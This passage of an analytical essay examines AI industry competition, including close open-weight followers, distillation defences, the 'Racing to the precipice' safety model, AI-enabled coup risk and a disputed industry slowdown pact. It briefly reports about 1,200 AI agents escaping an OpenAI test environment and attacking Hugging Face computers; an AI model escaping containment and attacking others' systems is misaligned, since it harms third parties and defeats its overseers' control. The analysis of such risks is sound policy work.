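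The margin doesn't measure Anthropic's profit per token, because operating costs also include research and staff. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, so the effect of its lower price will mostly appear in the fourth-quarter results.

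## How close followers change what the leaders do

With profits this thin, a closed developer has to earn back the cost of each model before a cheaper one matches it, and a lead of four to eight months leaves little time. That pressure could make the leaders spend less on new models, or release them faster. It could also affect who gets to use the best models and how long developers spend testing them.

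### Investment and the pace of releases

A short lead can discourage investment, because fewer companies will pay to invent something if others can copy it before it has earned back its cost. Governments grant patents for the same reason. But a close follower can also make the next model more worthwhile, because a developer that stops investing loses the profit on its existing model once the follower matches it. Aghion and Howitt, whose work Goldstein and Salib cite, allow for both effects.

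Suppose a new model costs $8 billion to train. With no close follower, the developer earns $1.5 billion a month from its old model, and the new one would raise this to $2 billion a month for a year. If a free model is about to eliminate the old model's profit, the new one would earn $1.5 billion a month until the follower caught up again.

| Follower | Extra profit from the new model | Left after training costs |
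|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | −$2 billion |
| Six months behind | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Four months behind | $6 billion | −$2 billion |

Here a follower six months behind leads the developer to make an investment it otherwise wouldn't, but a follower four months behind makes that investment a loss again.

So far the leaders have acted as if they could stay ahead only by investing. The largest US technology firms greatly increased their capital spending in 2026, and Taboga found that demand for AI chips didn't fall after DeepSeek R1. Releases also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, every 120 in the reasoning era and every 51 in the agent era.

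This is good evidence that followers at their present distance haven't deterred investment, but much weaker evidence that they caused the investment. Demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with each other. AI coding tools may also have shortened the time it takes to build a model.

Open-weight developers could still influence when the leaders put a finished model on sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and it immediately ranked first on a leaderboard where K3 had just ranked third. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back trained models to release when a rival announces one. Taboga says that the timing is consistent with this but that no public evidence confirms it.

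Anthropic couldn't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 could only have changed its release date. The timing could also be a coincidence, since at one release every 51 days, a new closed model would appear in the week after K3 about one time in seven. Developers do have finished models they haven't released, but safety tests and a shortage of chips can explain the wait as well as strategy can.

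### Who gets to use the best models

A close follower gives a leader a reason to limit access to its models, since every answer it sells could become training data for a competitor. Safety can also be a reason, as when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. One partner, the Firefox browser team, then fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The OECD warns that such selective access could favour companies that are already large in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance.

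Governments can also restrict access. In the summer of 2026, the US government hurriedly tried to limit Fable to American citizens, and the model was unavailable worldwide for three weeks, the Hindustan Times reported.

Restrictions like these lengthen the leaders' effective lead, because developers and their partners can use models that nobody else has. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimate of the American lead.

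The leaders also leave followers with less to copy. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation recovers half of that lead, or 6.5 months. That figure is a rough calculation from computing power and a few published experiments, not a measurement of how much time any company saved.

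If the estimate is about right, delaying releases hurts the leaders less than it seems to. If American developers held every model back for an extra six months, followers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap between the best models on each side to stay roughly the same. At first, though, customers would be comparing new open models with closed ones six months older than usual, and closed developers would find it harder to charge more.

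Developers can instead try to make copying harder without delaying anything. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%.

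The companies reported both figures themselves. Anthropic expects people to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A coding agent's actions also remain visible when it edits files on a customer's machine, so a follower can train on them and check the resulting code by running it.

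Restricting access can also drive customers away. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called the three weeks without Fable a "shot across the bow". The Hindustan Times reported that the episode led many companies to question their dependence on a single developer and to try open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers tripled their use of the top Chinese models in June, but low prices were already attracting customers to those models, so we can't tell how much of the increase the restriction caused.

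### Lead time as a safety margin

A developer that is well ahead can use part of its lead for testing. Anthropic's *2028* argues that Chinese developers close behind would push American ones to release models without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It would benefit commercially from both, but concern about competitive pressure is not limited to Anthropic. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

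#### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this worry into a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). It makes four main assumptions:

- Several teams are racing to build a single, enormously powerful AI, and only the first one to succeed matters.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
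- Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by a rival is worth 1 − *e*. The authors call *e* enmity.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses:

safety = lead over the second team ÷ *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, so its chance of a safe win would be less than 30%. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it. If the lead fell to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%.

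Extra teams can make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is *μ* ÷ (number of teams + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Greater enmity between teams also increases the danger. Both effects are weaker when *μ* is large, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In this model, more information can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. The chance of disaster is about 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 23% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Public leaderboards and frequent releases give AI companies a lot of this information.

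#### Applying it to AI companies

In the model, only the gap to the nearest rival matters when everyone's capability is known. OpenAI and Anthropic often release competing models within weeks of each other, so an open-weight model six months behind should add little to the pressure on either. The open-weight model would matter much more if the American leaders agreed to slow down together, because the nearest rival would then be Chinese.

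The model also leaves out that developers release one AI system after another, and that a company whose product causes harm can lose customers or face a lawsuit. Followers in the model don't learn from the leader, so they keep moving at the same speed if the leader slows down.

Events in 2026 suggest that competition leaves some room for caution. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It paused even though Anthropic was ahead of it among business customers, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

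How much a lead matters for safety also depends on how long the safety work takes. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety measures would take too little time to matter. It put America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. That argument is strong for a few weeks of testing but weaker for a slowdown of a year or more, which could use up most of the lead.

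### Concentrated control as a danger

A long lead reassures only people who trust whoever holds it. Anthropic pointed out in *2028* that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It was writing about the Chinese Communist Party, but the same reasoning applies to a company or an elected government.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes that broader case. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs and obeyed only a few leaders would remove that check. The paper counts exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of the main dangers, and recommends sharing capabilities among several independent groups. Publishing a model's weights is a crude way to do this,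 because criminals get the model too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a more immediate objection to letting a few AI companies regulate themselves. He accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Dario Amodei, who proposed slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it.

Open-weight models seem to be a weak protection against the concentration of power, because access to a model that is months old doesn't offset control of the newest models and the computers that run them. If two groups had the same weights but one had 16 times as much computing power, that group could run about 16 times as many copies. The newest models can also have abilities that outsiders don't have yet. Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools after about five months. During that time, Anthropic's partners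 could repair their software, but anyone who misused Mythos Preview would also have faced opponents with weaker tools.

Open weights therefore shorten a period of exclusive control without preventing it. This could be enough if seizing or entrenching power takes years. It would help much less if AI started to improve so quickly that a few months were decisive. Open models offer better protection against a company or government that cuts people off, as Fable's users discovered.

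### The dispute over slowing down together

If no company dares to slow down alone, competitors could slow down together, as Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed how much damage a more capable group of agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

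Amodei's plan had three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but he said some of the coordination among companies would need government support.

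An agreement among AI companies to develop products more slowly may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements among competitors that reduce output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a slowdown pact as such an agreement. Existing legal exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and welcomed federal safety rules, but said companies could start work without waiting for an exemption. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably the same day.

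Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable, and that competitors aren't allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

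The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Publicly supporting a proposal isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out, and the companies didn't visibly slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models at lower prices ten days after the essay, and stronger ones in November. These releases weaken the claim that subscribers lost anything, though we can't know how fast the companies would otherwise have moved.

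The government hasn't limited the pace of AI development either. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, but on 29 September he presented a voluntary accord. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal limits on self-improving AI. Such limits would avoid much of the antitrust problem because competitors wouldn't need a private deal. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic speeds everyone up by leading the field, though he thinks its lead helps it spread good safety practices.

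#### Followers outside the agreement

An American agreement or law wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. If they kept their current pace while the leaders slowed, the lead that was supposed to give the leaders time for extra safety work would shrink. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and wants it accompanied by stricter limits on chips and distillation.

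ChinaTalk thinks that if the leaders slowed down, the followers probably would too, at least partly, because they would have fewer new methods and outputs to copy. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones, compared with six or seven now. The rough formula for the lag also implies that American developers would lose only about three months if they gave up half their computing power.

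If the leaders halted completely, however, followers could keep learning from models already on sale and might catch up after a year or so. They would probably then publish their models' weights. Amodei isn't proposing a halt, but a long enough slowdown could have a similar result.

A model of the AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, casts doubt on relying on chip controls. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. On that view, giving China evidence of dangerous incidents could do more to protect a slowdown than restricting its chip supply.

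Followers would also make a slowdown expensive for the companies that joined it. In the bug-fixing example, a closed developer can't cover its running costs once the open model catches up. Each member would be tempted to break the agreement or to seek restrictions on developers outside it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Chinese state media have accused the Americans of wanting a slowdown because of Chinese competition. Limits on chips and distillation would protect both the leaders' profits and their time for safety work, so the proposal alone doesn't show which motive matters more.
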